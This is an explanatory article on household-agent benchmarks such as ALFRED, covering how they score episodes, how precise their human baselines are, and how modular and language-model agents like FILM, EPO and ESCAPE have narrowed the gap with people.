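# The gap between household AI agents and people on simulated instruction-following benchmarks

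## What the benchmarks ask and how they score

A household instruction-following benchmark tests computer programs, called household agents, that act in a simulated home. An agent receives an order in ordinary English, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker". It sees the home through a simulated camera or reads a written description of it, and takes one action after another until it decides that it has finished. Software then checks whether the home is in the required state. Researchers in embodied AI, the study of programs that act through a real or simulated body, use these tests because an agent can fail thousands of times without breaking anything, and because every agent works in the same rooms.

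*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these benchmarks, Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives. People completed 91% of its tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The first agent completed about 0.4%, and the system described in *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) reached 60.79%. How much these figures reflect a difference in skill depends on what an agent has to do in an episode, what help it gets, and what counts as completing a task.

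### One ALFRED episode

ALFRED runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. It uses 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. Each episode takes place in one room, so an "unseen home" in this literature means a single unfamiliar room, not a whole house.

The conference version of *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Thomason and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with the mug order. The agent starts somewhere in a kitchen with the goal sentence. It may also receive step-by-step instructions, of which this example has six: walk to the coffee maker on the right, pick up the dirty mug there, turn and walk to the sink, wash the mug, carry it back, and put it in the coffee maker. Some agents use these instructions and others work from the goal alone, and papers usually report the two settings separately.

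At every time step the agent gets one colour image from its own viewpoint. In Qian and colleagues' set-up, the image is 300 by 300 pixels and covers 60 degrees, so most of the room is out of sight at any moment. The image has no labels, and the agent gets no map. The agent then takes one of 13 actions. Five move the body or the camera (a 25 cm step ahead, a quarter turn left or right, a tilt up or down), seven act on objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and the last is "stop".

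To act on an object, the agent must also supply a mask, which marks the pixels it identifies as that object in the current image. The simulator compares the mask with the true outlines of the objects in view and selects the one with the highest intersection over union, which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. The mask doesn't include the object's name, so an agent that outlines a bowl instead of the mug will pick up the bowl. The simulator does the grasping once the mask has selected an object within reach, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to grip it.

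In the reference demonstration, the agent takes the mug from the coffee maker at around step 10, starts washing it at around step 27, and puts it back at step 50. Washing takes several actions (putting the mug in the sink, turning the tap on, turning it off, and taking the mug out), and each needs its own mask. The agent also has to remember where the coffee maker is, since it may be out of view by the time the mug is clean.

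The episode ends when the agent issues "stop", when it exceeds 1,000 steps, or when more than 10 of its actions fail. Failed actions include walking into a wall and trying to pick up a countertop. Some actions that the simulator accepts are still permanent mistakes. For example, an agent that slices the only apple in the kitchen can no longer deliver a whole one.

The software then compares the final positions and states of the objects with a list of goal conditions. The agent succeeds if any clean mug ends up in the coffee maker, regardless of the route it took.

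### Tasks, rooms and rules

ALFRED has seven task types. The examples follow the illustrations in the paper:

- Pick and place: put a book on the desk.
- Stack and place: put a fork in a cup, then put the cup on the counter.
- Pick two and place: put two spray bottles on the toilet tank.
- Examine in light: hold a credit card by a lit desk lamp.
- Heat and place: put a heated slice of potato on the counter.
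- Cool and place: put a chilled egg on the side table.
- Clean and place: put a washed sponge on the cart.

The potato example takes more steps than it appears to, because the agent has to find a knife and cut the potato before it can heat anything.

To make the data, Shridhar and colleagues had a planning program with full knowledge of the room solve each task, producing 8,055 demonstrations that averaged 50 actions. Crowd workers watched a video of each demonstration and wrote down the goal and the steps as if instructing a "smart robot". At least three workers described each demonstration, producing about 25,700 instructions. Other workers compared the descriptions and threw out those that did not match.

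The training set has 21,023 of these instructions, set in 108 rooms. Developers tune their agents on a validation set, with 820 instructions in rooms from the training set and 821 in four new rooms. The test set has 1,533 instructions in familiar rooms and 1,529 in eight rooms that appear nowhere else. The main result is the success rate in those eight rooms, which tests transfer to new surroundings, but only narrowly. Although 1,529 instructions are plenty for a precise average, eight rooms are a small sample of the kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms an agent might encounter.

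The ALFRED leaderboard allows agents to use only colour images and language on the test set. Developers may use depth readings, true object outlines and any other data from inside the simulator only in training. Teams run their agents on their own machines and submit the resulting lists of actions, at most once a week, for the leaderboard's server to replay and score. The Embodied AI Workshop's *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge* (2023) kept the same restriction and ranked entries by unseen success rate. Teams that broke the restriction could be disqualified.

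### How the scores work

An episode succeeds only if every goal condition holds at the end. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

The goal-condition score gives partial credit. For each episode it is the number of conditions met divided by the number required, and the benchmark averages this over all episodes. An ALFRED task has 2.55 conditions on average. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, a text version of ALFRED, spell out the conditions for "put a hot potato on the countertop":

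1. The agent has heated some object.
2. A potato is on the countertop.
3. A potato that the agent has heated is on the countertop.

Suppose an agent heats one potato, leaves it in the microwave and puts a different, cold potato on the countertop. It has met the first two conditions but not the third, so its goal-condition score is 2/3, or about 67%, and its success score is 0. An agent that did the equivalent in every three-condition episode would score about 67% on goal conditions without carrying out a single instruction.

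Goal conditions also vary in how much work they take, from a dozen actions to almost none. Shridhar and colleagues trained one model without showing it any instructions, and in unseen test rooms it still met 6.6% of the goal conditions while completing 0.2% of the tasks. A goal-condition score of a few per cent is therefore no evidence that an agent understood its instructions.

Path-length weighting reduces either score when the agent takes more actions than the reference demonstration:

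weighted score = score × R / max(R, A)

Here R is the number of actions in the reference demonstration and A is the number the agent took. If the reference for the mug task has 50 actions and the agent succeeds in 100, its weighted success is 1 × 50/100 = 0.5. If the agent succeeds in 40, the divisor stays at 50 and the weighted success is 1, so there is no bonus for beating the reference. A failed episode gets 0 however short it was. The goal-condition score is weighted the same way, so an agent that met two of three conditions in twice the reference length would get 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

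The reference is demanding because the planner knew where everything was, whereas an agent in a new kitchen may have to open three cupboards before it finds the mug. Each extra cupboard lowers its weighted score, even if looking there was sensible. A low weighted score can therefore mean that the agent often fails, or that it succeeds slowly. To separate the two, Qian and colleagues divide the weighted success rate by the plain one, which gives the average of R / max(R, A) over the episodes that the agent completed. For example, a success rate of 60% and a weighted rate of 45% give 0.75.

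### What the agent gets for free

Other household benchmarks borrow ALFRED's tasks or use similar ones, but they differ in how much of the work the agent has to do itself. To wash the mug in ALFRED, the agent must recognise the sink, the tap and the mug in the image and outline each of them. In ALFWorld's text mode, it types a single command to clean the mug with the sink, and the program does the rest.

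ALFWorld starts an episode with a written list of the furniture in the room. A sample in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) begins "You are in the middle of a room", names an armchair and a coffee table, and gives the task of putting a pillow in the armchair. The agent then moves between pieces of furniture and reads what is on or in them. ALFWorld leaves out stacking and slicing, reducing the seven task types to six, and tests agents on 140 tasks in seen rooms and 134 in unseen ones. It also has a visual mode, so a reported ALFWorld score needs to be labeled with the mode used.

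EB-ALFRED is one of four environments in *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tests general-purpose models that take in images and text. The agent sees first-person images but acts through eight ready-made skills, such as "find", which takes it to an object it names. It also receives a list of 171 to 298 possible actions, depending on the objects in the room, and a written message when an action fails. The agent can learn what the room contains from such a list, called an admissible-action list. The 300 test tasks fall into six groups of 50, which differ in how the instruction is worded or how long the task is.

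In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) compare ALFWorld and EB-ALFRED, two benchmarks derived from ALFRED. In ALFWorld, the agent can travel only to furniture and large appliances, so it has to search for small objects. In EB-ALFRED, it can go straight to any object, but the instructions are harder because they may describe an object by its appearance or location without naming it, whereas ALFWorld's instructions follow fixed templates. An episode can last up to 50 actions in ALFWorld and 30 in EB-ALFRED. All of EB-ALFRED's tasks come from ALFRED's seen rooms, so they don't test how an agent trained on ALFRED performs in new surroundings.

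Two other benchmarks go beyond ALFRED's tasks. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,000 tasks in which a robot and a person share the housework in 60 simulated houses. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) used a survey of what people need to help choose its 1,000 everyday activities, which are set in 50 homes, shops, restaurants and offices. Its simulator, OmniGibson, models fluids and flexible materials, so pouring and folding are simulated physically.

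| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | First-person images | Short moves and turns; object actions aimed with a pixel mask |
| ALFWorld (text mode) | Written lists of furniture and visible objects | Typed commands, such as "go to", "take" and "clean" |
| EB-ALFRED | First-person images, a list of possible actions, messages about failures | Eight ready-made skills, including "find" |
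| PARTNR | A written description of rooms, furniture and objects found so far | Ready-made skills, used alongside a partner |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Camera images and readings from the robot's body | The robot's joints, or ready-made skills in some experiments |

The usual labels for these differences, "high-level" and "low-level" action, are used inconsistently. Yang and colleagues class ALFRED as high-level, presumably because picking up a mug is one command. The ALFWorld paper calls the same actions low-level because it compares them with typed commands that each replace several of them. Success rates from different rows of the table can't be compared without knowing what each agent received and what it had to control, even where the instructions are word for word the same.

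### Two ways to state a gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the human reference score minus the agent's score, in percentage points. Both scores must be on the same metric and come from the same rooms. For ALFRED, this limits the comparison to unseen rooms, because Shridhar and colleagues tested people only there.

The other measure is the ratio of failure rates. If people succeed in 90% of episodes on a hypothetical benchmark and an agent succeeds in 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. People fail in 10% of episodes and the agent in 40%, so the agent fails four times as often.

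The difference in success rates and the ratio of failure rates can rank the same results in opposite orders. On a second invented benchmark, people succeed 99% of the time and the agent 89%. The gap narrows to 10 points, but the agent fails 11 times as often as people do. The ratio might reasonably matter more to someone deciding whether to let the agent work in a kitchen.

The ratio of failure rates is unstable, though, when people hardly ever fail. If the 99% human success rate came from 100 trials, it reflects a single failure. A second failure would have cut the ratio from 11 to 5.5, but the gap only from 10 percentage points to 9. The gap in points is therefore the steadier measure for benchmarks with few human trials, and the ratio is worth adding when there are enough human episodes to estimate the failure rate reliably.

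## How people were tested and what the human scores mean

ALFRED's human reference score comes from one small trial. Shridhar and colleagues drew 100 instructions at random from the 1,529 in the unseen test rooms. Five people carried out 20 each with a keyboard and mouse, after a chance to get used to the simulator. They had the same actions and restrictions as the agents, so presumably a person's episode also ended after more than ten failed actions.

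| | Success rate | Success rate, path-length weighted | Goal-condition score | Goal-condition score, path-length weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0% | 85.8% | 94.5% | 87.6% |
| First agent | 0.4% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 4.3% |

Dividing 85.8 by 91.0 gives about 0.94, so a successful participant needed roughly 53 actions where the planner needed 50. That is surprisingly close for people in an unfamiliar room, and the design of the trial probably explains part of it. Shridhar and colleagues sampled "directives", their term for a goal together with its step-by-step instructions, so the participants apparently read sentences that told them where to walk and what to pick up. An agent that works from the goal alone has a harder task.

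The rooms also became familiar quickly, because the unseen test set has only eight. Anyone who completed 20 tasks must have done at least 12 in a room they had already worked in. Small objects move between episodes, but the fridge and sink stay where they are. The first agent started every episode with no memory of earlier ones.

A third possible advantage is that people didn't have to outline objects themselves. Shridhar and colleagues don't explain how a participant's mouse input became a pixel mask. If people only had to click on the mug and the interface filled in its outline, they avoided one of the harder things an agent must do in ALFRED.

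### How precise the 91% is

ALFRED's leaderboard posts the human success rate as 0.9100, with no sample size or margin of error. Four decimal places are generous for 91 successes in 100 attempts. A 95% confidence interval gives a better idea of which underlying success rates are compatible with that result. The Wilson interval suits proportions close to 100%, where the textbook "plus or minus" formula works badly:

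centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.91), n is the number of episodes (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 0.929/1.038 = 0.895 and the half-width is 0.0593/1.038 = 0.057, so the interval runs from 83.8% to 95.2%.

People scored 30 percentage points higher than the 60.79% that Qian and colleagues reported for the agent in 2026, but given the interval around the human score alone, the gap could be anywhere from 23 to 34 points. The ratio of failure rates is much less certain. The agent fails 4.4 times as often as people if the true human failure rate is 9%, and between 2.4 and 8.2 times as often across the interval. Most of this uncertainty comes from the human score, since the agent's score has a sampling error of only about 2.4 points either way.

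Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the 100 episodes are independent, when they came from only five people. Shridhar and colleagues do not report individual scores. One person might have failed nine of 20 episodes while the other four never failed, or four people might have failed twice each and the fifth once. Both patterns average 91%, but the first would suggest that most people can do nearly all the tasks and that one participant struggled with the keyboard.

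Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With m = 20 and assuming a modest ρ of 0.05, the 100 episodes carry as much information as about 51 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 80% to 96%. No plausible correction of this kind closes a 30-point gap, but a better trial would be needed to support claims that an agent is "within five points of human performance" on ALFRED.

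### Why anyone failed

People failed nine of the 100 episodes, which may seem surprising for tasks such as putting things on tables. Shridhar and colleagues don't analyse these failures, but the average goal-condition score of 94.5% gives some indication of how far people fell short. The 91 successes contribute 91 points to that average, which leaves 3.5 points for the nine failures, so people met about 39% of the conditions in those episodes on average. If every failure had missed just one condition out of two or three, the figure would have been between 50% and 67%. At least some of the failures therefore missed more than one condition, or involved tasks with a single condition and so no partial credit.

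Wrong instructions may explain some of the human failures. The goal check tests for the state that the original demonstration produced, even if the instructions describe a different one. For example, if the demonstration used a potato but the instructions say "egg", a participant who heats an egg fails.

The workers who compared the descriptions of each demonstration caught errors of this kind. The descriptions they rejected by majority vote typically named the wrong object or direction, and another worker wrote a replacement for each. But the checkers didn't see the video, so they could only test whether the descriptions agreed with each other. They could miss vague descriptions and errors that two of the three workers shared.

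The sample annotations in Shridhar and colleagues' paper show that workers' descriptions still varied and left out details. When the agent put two pencils in the drawer of a bedside table, one worker called the destination a drawer, another a cabinet and the third a stand. In another demonstration, the agent washed a cloth and returned it to a rack, which one worker summarized as "Clean a red cloth." A person given only that sentence could wash the cloth, leave it in the sink and fail. The same worker's step-by-step instructions do mention the rack, which is another reason to think that such instructions helped the participants.

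Slips with the controls are just as plausible, and people can't undo a mistaken slice any more than agents can.

All the tasks were possible. The team discarded any set-up that its planner couldn't solve, and replayed the demonstrations to confirm that a "perfect" model could reproduce them. The human score of 91% is therefore not the highest possible score. People with an hour's practice might well exceed it, and so might an agent. Shridhar and colleagues concluded from the trial only that the instructions matched the demonstrations well. The trial supports that conclusion better than it supports an exact figure for human ability.

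### Tests and collections of successes

Much larger sets of human data exist for household tasks, but most were collected to train agents or to calibrate scores. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) paired crowd workers to produce conversations for agents to learn from. One worker, the Commander, saw the task and could look up where objects were. The other, the Follower, controlled a simulated robot in AI2-THOR and learned the task from the Commander through a chat window. Workers first had to pass a tutorial in which they made coffee and cooked a slice of potato. The 12 types of task range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. Followers took 132 actions on average in successful sessions, compared with 50 in an ALFRED demonstration.

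The pairs completed 3,320 of 4,365 sessions, or 76% (the paper prints 74.17%, which doesn't match its own counts). The difference from ALFRED's 91% isn't good evidence of a difference in household skill. Some sessions failed because a connection dropped or a worker stopped responding. In others, the Follower couldn't get the simulator to accept an object in a particular place, or an object started out where it was hard to see. Success was lowest for preparing breakfast, the longest task, and for boiling a potato, where workers had to realise that they could fill a pot from a cup. Padmakumar and colleagues treat the success rate mainly as a measure of how hard the tasks were to complete despite "coordination and simulator quirks". ALFRED uses the same simulator, so awkward object placement may account for some of its nine human failures too.

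Padmakumar and colleagues kept only the successful sessions, then dropped some that wouldn't replay properly, which left 3,047 for the benchmark. People's success rate on these sessions is 100% because the failures were removed, while their success rate on everything they attempted is 76%. Neither figure is a human score for the test that agents take. In one version of that test, the agent receives the finished conversation and must carry out the whole task from it, with no partner to ask when it can't find an object. A fair human score would require new participants to work from the same transcripts.

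Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021) recorded 500 virtual reality demonstrations for *BEHAVIOR*, the 100-activity forerunner of BEHAVIOR-1K, with five for each activity. Volunteers and members of the research team wore a headset and controlled a simulated two-handed body. The demonstrations total 758.5 minutes, about a minute and a half each, and all were successful.

Srivastava and colleagues use the recordings of people to measure an agent's efficiency: how long it takes, how far it travels, how much its hands move and how much it disturbs the room, each relative to a person doing the same activity. Successful recordings suit this purpose because the time taken by someone who gave up halfway would be a poor standard, but they can't show how often people fail.

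Selecting which human attempts to keep can also make the human standard stricter than ordinary human performance. For its 2025 challenge, BEHAVIOR supplied 10,000 demonstrations by expert operators, with quality control that ruled out failed grasps and accidental collisions. Such demonstrations also set the agents' time limit. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports that the limit was twice the mean length of a human demonstration in 2025 and 1.5 times in the 2026 evaluation. An agent that drops a plate and picks it up again must therefore finish within a limit based on demonstrations without such mistakes. That may be a reasonable engineering target, but there is no human success rate to compare with the agent's. PARTNR and EmbodiedEval, a test of general-purpose models, do have scores from people who attempted the tasks, so they allow the same kind of comparison as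 ALFRED.

### What a human baseline should report

Small details of procedure can change a human score substantially. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for questions about images, with 153 participants and 960 questions from ten benchmarks. People answered 67% correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people under the first procedure and six did under the second.

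Those exact figures don't carry over to household tasks, because people look at a simulated kitchen for longer than 80 milliseconds. Kang and colleagues' result on V\*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large images, is more relevant. The published human accuracy on V\* is 98.95%, but participants in the new study reached at most 60.6%. The two tests used different questions and answer formats, but Kang and colleagues also suspect that some details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. They advise researchers to let people zoom in on such images or to label the score as limited by the display.

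Household benchmarks can also give people and agents different information, and sometimes people get more. The people who played the Follower in TEACh saw images of 900 by 900 pixels, a map of the room and messages explaining why an action had failed. The first agents tested on TEACh worked from images shrunk to 300 by 300 pixels or less. Shridhar and colleagues don't report the size of the images people saw for ALFRED.

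ALFRED's human trial is still better documented than most. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced image-question benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, reports should include the number of participants, the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the AI test. For ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues give the number of participants, the sampling method and the interface, and they state that people and AI agents faced the same restrictions. They don't say who the participants were, how they were recruited or how long they practised. The practice time could have been stated briefly, as in *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite* (2025), which reports a ten-person comparison of three ways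 to control a simulated robot, with ten minutes of practice on each.

The biggest weakness in ALFRED's design is that each of the 100 instructions went to only one person. When that person failed, we can't tell from the results whether the instruction was misleading or the person made a mistake. *RoTA-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, avoided this problem by having people complete its whole test set four times, with a different participant for each block of 20 tasks. Participants used the same actions as the models, saw the same prompts and images, and had no practice. All 400 attempts succeeded, which puts the lower end of the Wilson interval at 99%, though the participants were all undergraduates and the tasks don't involve housework. If ALFRED's five participants had each attempted the same 20 instructions, the trial would have covered fewer tasks but required the same 100 attempts,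 and any instruction that all five people failed could have been identified as a bad one.

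## How far systems built for ALFRED have come

The first ALFRED agent completed about six of the 1,529 instructions in the unseen test rooms. In April 2026, Qian and colleagues reported that their agent, ESCAPE, had completed about 930, or 60.79%. *EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a slightly higher score of 62.35%. Qian and colleagues cite EPO but leave it out of their comparison, which treats ThinkBot (57.82%) as the previous best. The later *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported 47.61%.

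The table gives success rates on the test set, mostly from Qian and colleagues' comparison. The "Steps" column shows whether the agent received step-by-step instructions as well as the goal.

| Agent | Year | Steps | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (Seq2Seq) | 2020 | Yes | 4.00% | 0.40% | 3.6 |
| MOCA | 2021 | Yes | 26.81% | 7.65% | 19.2 |
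| E.T. | 2021 | Yes | 38.42% | 8.57% | 29.9 |
| ABP | 2021 | Yes | 44.55% | 15.43% | 29.1 |
| FILM | 2021 | Yes | 27.67% | 26.49% | 1.2 |
| LGS-RPA | 2022 | Yes | 40.05% | 35.41% | 4.6 |
| Prompter | 2022 | Yes | 51.17% | 45.32% | 5.9 |
| CAPEAM | 2023 | Yes | 51.79% | 46.11% | 5.7 |
| ThinkBot | 2023 | Yes | 62.69% | 57.82% | 4.9 |
| DISCO | 2024 | Yes | 59.50% | 56.50% | 3.0 |
| EPO | 2024 | Yes | 64.79% | 62.35% | 2.4 |
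| ESCAPE | 2026 | Yes | 65.09% | 60.79% | 4.3 |
| ESCAPE | 2026 | No | 61.24% | 56.04% | 5.2 |
| RePlan-Bot | 2026 | Yes | 52.05% | 47.61% | 4.4 |

Differences of a few points between agents mean little. EPO's lead over ESCAPE is about 24 instructions, and published figures for a single agent can vary by more than that. Qian and colleagues list CAPEAM at 46.11%, while Zhao and colleagues list it at 50.36%, a figure they took from the leaderboard. Gong and colleagues got 43.17% when they ran CAPEAM themselves.

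Scores rose fastest in 2021 and 2022, and no later system in the table has beaten EPO. ALFRED's leaderboard accepts entries without a paper, so there may be a higher score that no paper reports. The plateau is also weak evidence about the best AI models of 2026, because the two leading agents use older ones. ESCAPE processes instructions with BERT, a language model from 2018, and EPO runs on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023.

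### From images straight to actions

The first agent was a single neural network trained to imitate the demonstrations. It predicted the next action and its mask from the instruction and the current image, and it kept no map of the room. An early challenge run by ALFRED's organisers drew 17 submissions, and the winners, Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani, reached 4.5%.

Better networks of this kind improved mostly in rooms from their training. E.T., by Pashevich, Schmid and Sun, completed 38.42% of tasks in seen rooms and 8.57% in unseen ones. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) describes another direct network, which combined several views of the room and completed 29.16% of tasks in seen rooms and 8.37% in unseen ones. A network that imitates demonstrations can learn patterns that work only in the training rooms,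 such as turning left at a particular fridge to reach the sink. Qian and colleagues also blame the lack of a lasting spatial memory, which makes an agent search places it has already visited.

ABP (Agent with the Big Picture) succeeded on 15.43% of tasks in unseen rooms, but its path-length weighted success rate there was 1.08%. The weighted rate is about 7% of the unweighted one, so a successful episode took roughly 14 times as many actions as the reference demonstration. ABP presumably spent most of those actions turning to look around.

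### How a modular agent works

FILM, published by Min and colleagues in 2021, split the job into parts. Qian and colleagues describe its language processing, and Gong and colleagues describe how agents of this type search and move. With the order to wash a mug and put it in the coffee maker, such an agent works as follows:

1. **Parse the order.** A BERT model assigns the instruction to one of ALFRED's seven task types, here "clean and place". It then fills in four details: the object (mug), the final destination (coffee maker), any movable container (none) and whether to slice the object (no).
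2. **Fill in a template.** Each task type has a fixed list of subgoals. For "clean and place" the list is to pick up the object, clean it in the sink and put it in its destination.
3. **Build a map.** The agent labels the objects in each image and estimates how far away they are. It uses both to mark the objects on a grid of the room seen from above.
4. **Search.** If no mug is on the map yet, a trained network turns the map into a coarse 8 × 8 grid of likely places. The agent heads for the likeliest.
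5. **Move.** A route planner finds a path around the obstacles on the map, and the agent carries it out in steps and turns.
6. **Act.** On arrival, the agent looks for a mug in the current image, outlines it and runs a fixed action such as "pick up".

FILM's success rate was almost 11 points lower than E.T.'s in seen rooms but three times as high in unseen rooms. The division of labour among FILM's components helps to explain both results. If the map is right, a route planner works as well in a new kitchen as in an old one, but it also gains nothing from having seen the kitchen before. The language model only has to choose among a few options and doesn't have to learn how to move around.

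The templates also give the agent a lot of knowledge about how ALFRED's designers built the tasks. A new kind of task, such as wiping a table, would need an eighth template. Even within the seven existing types, the fixed lists can leave out necessary steps. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a sponge is in a closed cabinet, and the plan includes picking up the sponge but not opening the cabinet.

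Other modular agents handle individual parts differently. *HLSM*, by Blukis and colleagues, keeps a three-dimensional map as its memory. LGS-RPA, as described in *OPEx* (2024), uses landmarks to guide its search and learns to adjust its position before handling an object. Position matters even when the plan and the map are correct, because "pick up" fails if the agent stands half a metre too far from a mug. DISCO added networks for fine movements, which Qian and colleagues credit with better alignment between the agent and its target. Prompter and CAPEAM reached the mid-forties but still relied on hand-written strategies for cases such as objects that change state.

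### Language models as planners

Large language models can write subgoals for an order that no fixed template fits, but the early results were poor. LLM-Planner, which shows a language model a few examples and then asks it for a plan, scored 13.41% in unseen test rooms, according to *OPEx*. FILM, which uses seven templates, scored about twice as high.

ThinkBot used a language model to infer steps missing from the instructions and a separate component to predict where objects were. Its success rate was 57.82%, but it was slow, with a path-length weighted success rate of only 26.93%.

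EPO uses two copies of Llama 2. One turns the instructions into subgoals, and the other turns each subgoal into actions. Zhao and colleagues describe an instruction to pick up "the dog" from a desk. The object was a statue of a dog, and the planner correctly produced "pick up statue". In another case, the instruction mentioned a cup but the agent had detected a mug, and the trained planner changed the target to the mug.

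Zhao and colleagues trained the two models partly on tasks without worked solutions. They first trained a third language model to score a proposed subgoal or action, given what the agent had detected and whether its attempts had worked. This scoring model then ranked alternative proposals for the tasks without solutions. Training made the higher-ranked proposal more likely relative to the lower-ranked one. A second term in the training objective pushed the output towards the exact wording of the higher-ranked proposal, because the agent can't execute a sensible subgoal written in the wrong format.

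The ranking helped most when worked solutions were scarce. It raised success in the unseen validation rooms from 46.89% to 50.91% when only 10% of the training data had solutions, but only from 53.83% to 54.81% when all of it did.

Feedback from the simulated home made a larger difference. When EPO's planner was told whether interactions had worked, success in the unseen validation rooms rose from 43.97% to 53.83%, with the same fixed program carrying out the subgoals. Replacing that program with a language model that received no feedback cut success to 29.07%. This model had learned from demonstrations in which most objects lay in the open, so it often tried to pick up an object, such as a pen, before opening the drawer that held it. Feedback and preference training raised success to 55.42%, less than two points above the fixed program's 53.83%. A language model was therefore useful in EPO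 mainly when it received information about what the agent had found and tried.

### ESCAPE's map and its interruptible routes

Qian and colleagues kept FILM's parser and templates in ESCAPE to compare it fairly with earlier modular agents. ESCAPE still scored 34 points higher than FILM in unseen rooms. Because the language processing was the same, the improvement has to come from mapping, finding and handling objects.

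Most modular agents before ESCAPE work from the image to the map. They estimate the distance to each pixel and then place its label on the grid. If the estimate is wrong, the mug lands in the wrong cell, and such errors build up over a long task. ESCAPE works from the map to the image. It divides an area of 25 by 25 metres into 100 × 100 cells, each as wide as one of the agent's steps. For every cell, it takes points at several heights and calculates where each would appear in the current image:

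z′ × [x′, y′, 1]ᵀ = P × [x, y, z, 1]ᵀ

Here (x, y, z) is a point in the room, P is the camera's known projection matrix, (x′, y′) is the matching position in the image, and z′ is the point's depth in front of the camera. ESCAPE collects visual features from around (x′, y′) and uses them to update the cell. This avoids a separate depth estimate, but a point on the counter and a point on the wall behind it can fall on the same pixel, so the network has to learn in training which one is visible.

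At each step, ESCAPE combines the new features with its memory of the room, so the coffee maker stays on the map when the agent turns to the sink. Removing this link to earlier steps cut success in the unseen validation rooms from 61.27% to 27.16%.

The memory also helps the agent outline objects. To pick up bread, ESCAPE averages the features of all the cells where it has mapped bread, then uses the matching pixels in the current image as the mask. The agent doesn't have to tell one loaf from another, because ALFRED accepts any object of the right kind.

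ESCAPE begins each episode with four quarter turns to look all around. If the target isn't on the map, it walks to a randomly chosen free cell and repeats this until it detects the target. It then plans the shortest route to a spot within a metre of the target's most probable position.

Earlier agents followed such a route to its end, but ESCAPE can leave it early. As ESCAPE walks, a second network checks each image for objects within reach. If the agent is heading for a potato across the kitchen and sees another on a nearby counter, it abandons the route and picks up the nearer potato. If it can't reach that potato, it continues along the old route or plans a new one. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, interrupting the route cut a pickup from five steps to two.

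To train this second network, the team labeled which objects were within reach in 332,432 images. They did this using a planner with full knowledge of the rooms, which ALFRED permits in training.

ESCAPE's design improved efficiency more than success. Its success rate in unseen rooms was 3 points higher than ThinkBot's, but its path-length weighted success was 20 points higher, at 46.82%. Its efficiency could probably improve further, because random exploration is a crude way to search a kitchen. A person looking for an egg would start with the fridge.

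### How much unfamiliar rooms still matter

E.T. and ABP each scored about 29 or 30 points lower in unseen rooms than in seen ones, while ESCAPE scored 4.3 points lower. Most of this narrowing came with FILM, which scored only 1.2 points lower, partly because familiar rooms helped it so little. Later modular agents scored much higher in both kinds of room and kept the difference below six points.

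ESCAPE scores 30.2 points below people in unseen rooms. If it had done as well there as in seen rooms, the gap would have been 25.9 points, so by this measure unfamiliar surroundings account for about a seventh of the gap.

The estimate is rough because the two test sets contain different rooms and different instructions. If the unseen rooms are easier, the comparison understates how much unfamiliar rooms lower scores. That may have happened in the validation set, where EPO, when trained on all the data, scored 54.81% in unseen rooms and 50.24% in seen ones. The test set has only eight unseen rooms, so the same could be true there. But unfamiliarity can't explain the 35% of tasks that ESCAPE fails in rooms from its own training set.

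### The gap that remains

| Unseen test rooms | People | ESCAPE | Gap (points) | EPO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.0% | 60.79% | 30.2 | 62.35% | 28.7 |
| Goal-condition score | 94.5% | 68.60% | 25.9 | 67.52% | 27.0 |
| Success rate, path-length weighted | 85.8% | 46.82% | 39.0 | 51.99% | 33.8 |

ESCAPE fails about 4.4 times as often as people and EPO about 4.2 times, though both ratios have wide margins of error because the human trial covered 100 episodes. The size of the gap depends more on the metric than on which of the two agents is compared with people. ESCAPE is 26 points behind people when partial credit counts and 39 points behind when speed counts.

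The gap on goal conditions is smaller than the gap on success because agents get some credit, though not much, for tasks they fail. ESCAPE's goal-condition score is 7.8 points higher than its success rate. It failed 39.2% of episodes, so it met about a fifth of the conditions in an average failure. Most of its failures were therefore not near misses, such as washing the mug and then leaving it in the wrong place, which would have earned considerably more credit. The same calculation gives about 39% for people, although from only nine failures.

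The path-weighted gap reflects both failed tasks and extra actions. Dividing ESCAPE's weighted success by its plain success gives 0.77, compared with 0.94 for people. At those ratios, a task that takes 50 actions in the reference demonstration would take ESCAPE about 65 and people about 53. If ESCAPE matched people's efficiency on the tasks it completed, its weighted score would be about 57.3%. Extra actions thus account for about 10.5 points of the 39-point gap, and failed tasks for the other 28.5.

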